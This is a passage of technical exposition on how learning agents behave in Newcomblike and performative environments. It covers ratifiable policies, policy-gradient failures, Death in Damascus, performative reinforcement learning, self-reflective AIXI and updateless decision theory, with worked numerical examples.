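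The result changes if the predictor responds to the agent's policy instead of its individual actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study decision processes in which rewards and transitions depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. In their example, a self-driving car experiments by randomly alternating between careful and aggressive days. Other drivers can't tell which is which, and careful driving may look better. Once many such cars are on the road and people know they always drive carefully, some drivers cut them off, so careful driving becomes slower and less safe than it was in the experiment.

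Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. Formally, if $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ is the expected return from action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, then

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} q_\pi(a' \mid s)$$

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a learner that estimates the value of actions, as Q-learning does, can settle only on a policy that is ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always chooses the action with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If it settled on a policy that used an inferior action, its estimates would eventually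 rank that action below a better one, and it would move away from that policy.

A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes (takes only the closed box) with probability $p$, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. The closed box is worth 10 points when full, and the other box is always worth 5. One-boxing therefore earns $10p$ on average, two-boxing earns $5 + 10p$, and the policy as a whole earns $5 + 5p$. Because two-boxing earns 5 more at any fixed $p$, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which earns 5 points, while always one-boxing earns 10.

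| Chance of one-boxing, $p$ | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The learner always finds that two-boxing earns 5 points more, so it two-boxes more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. The only ratifiable policy is always to two-box, which earns 5, although always one-boxing would earn 10. If the learner stopped exploring early enough, it might keep one-boxing, but only because it would no longer find that two-boxing earns more.

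The basic policy-gradient update has the same fault. It changes $p$ in proportion to the difference between the two actions' rewards, $10p - (5 + 10p) = -5$. But the policy's average reward, $5 + 5p$, rises with $p$, so the update moves $p$ in the wrong direction. It accounts for how reward depends on the action taken, but not how the environment responds to the policy. Evolution strategies compare whole policies, so they would move towards one-boxing, since the average reward is 8 at $p = 0.6$ and 7.5 at $p = 0.5$.

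Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. The agent gets 10 points if it survives. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability, which earns 5 points on average.

A common type of learner explores a small share $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. It can never choose evenly between two cities. If it prefers Damascus and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, staying earns 1 point on average and fleeing earns 9, so it eventually switches its preference to Aleppo, where the same thing happens. Whichever city it prefers, it earns only 1.8 points on average, and this falls towards 0 as it explores less. Learners that give similar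 probabilities to actions with similar estimated values do better. In a version where going to Aleppo is less dangerous, they usually found the best mixture of the two actions if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

### Retraining after the world responds

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies a similar problem in mainstream machine learning, where deploying a policy changes its environment. A developer can deploy a policy, observe the changed environment, train the best policy for it, and repeat. With a suitable regularizer, an extra term in the objective, this process converges on a "performatively stable" policy, which is the best one for the environment it produces.

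A stable policy is not necessarily the best one. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a developer who starts with a policy of pure one-boxing would observe that the closed box is always full. Retraining on that data would produce a policy that takes both boxes, and the predictor would then leave the closed box empty. Two-boxing would then be stable, but it would earn half the reward of one-boxing. In Death in Damascus, retraining without a regularizer would make the policy alternate between the cities forever.

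The gap between stable and optimal policies depends on how strongly the environment responds. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) bounds this gap for one class of large problems, so retraining can still come close to the best result. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the optimal policy directly. It estimates how reward changes with the policy by comparing nearby policies, each in the environment it produces. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm finds the optimal policy in polynomial time.

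The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and every state to come up often enough. It also requires a regularizer, here a bonus for random behaviour, large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The "optimal" policy is the best one with that bonus included, so it may be more random than the designer wants.

### An agent that predicts its own next moves

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together, makes its choices evidentially. After history $h$, it chooses

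$$\arg\max_{a_t} \; E_\xi\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h, a_t\Big]$$

where $\xi$ is its joint prediction, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is that reward's weight. Everitt and colleagues' agents choose a whole plan and assume that they will carry it out. Wyeth's agent chooses only its next action and predicts the rest.

This lets the self-reflective agent allow for faults that would change its later actions. Soares described a game in which an agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take ten. Cracking it takes a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI couldn't handle this because it doesn't model itself as hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own calculations would learn from experience which ones produce heat. He considers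 the problem harder if overheating makes the agent take actions it didn't intend, as radiation does to the clean-up robot. Unlike AIXI, the self-reflective agent can learn to expect these unintended actions.

Wyeth distinguishes two kinds of corrupted action. In a "noisy" situation, a different action has a small fixed chance of replacing the chosen one, and the agent chooses the best action given that noise. In an "out-of-control" situation, the agent's choice has no effect on what happens, so every choice is equally good.

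A fault that consistently relabels actions can still defeat the agent. If something always swaps "save" and "delete", the agent works out that saving is better, selects "save" and deletes the file. Wyeth accepts this because he thinks a decision theory should identify which action the agent wants to happen. Empirical Sarsa has the same limitation.

The agent never divides by zero, because $\xi$ gives some probability to every finite history. But a well-defined estimate can still be bad, as with the program that associated the better command with radiation damage. Wyeth leaves open what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became almost certain of what it would do.

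### Are such cases rare?

Predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem may be rare, and Bell and colleagues agree that most real situations only partly resemble that problem, since most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond to its actions rather than its policy. They therefore expect practical methods to extend ordinary value-based learning, perhaps by detecting and correcting its failures.

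Everitt and colleagues think such problems are fairly common, because a problem of this kind requires only that an action be evidence about something it doesn't cause. When the stakes are as high as in Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is right 50.05% of the time is enough to make an evidential agent take one box. Employers predict whether staff are trustworthy, and parents predict what their children will do. Programs are easier to predict than people, because others can read their code or run copies. The supervisor that checked policies in a simulation before the real job was a predictor of this kind.

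Such cases seem to matter least for a program working alone in a disposable sandbox, where little responds to its policy. They matter more for a widely used product whose users, competitors and attackers can learn how it behaves.

### Choosing the whole policy in advance

A designer can avoid many of these problems by evaluating policies instead of actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an agent that does this in a version of Newcomb's problem where the closed box may contain $10 and the other contains $1. The agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, which is the best policy. It also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus. But the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues agree that learning the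 value of whole policies would in principle avoid the failures they describe, but say it hasn't yet been shown to be practical.

Updateless decision theory applies the same idea to what an agent learns. The agent does whatever it would have committed to before it learned anything. Demski and Garrabrant explain this with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card, each equally likely, and can show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability $p$ that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he infers that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents, so an updateless Alice hides even a low card.

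This works only if the earlier agent could have foreseen every situation. A Bayesian agent's prior covers every possibility it will ever consider, but a real agent has to think of new ones. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* identifies a further difficulty with facts that an agent discovers by calculation. A logical inductor, unlike a Bayesian agent, has no suitable prior to return to. A program that has worked out from the kernel's source code that a command is fatal may have no clear way to determine what it should have committed to before the calculation.
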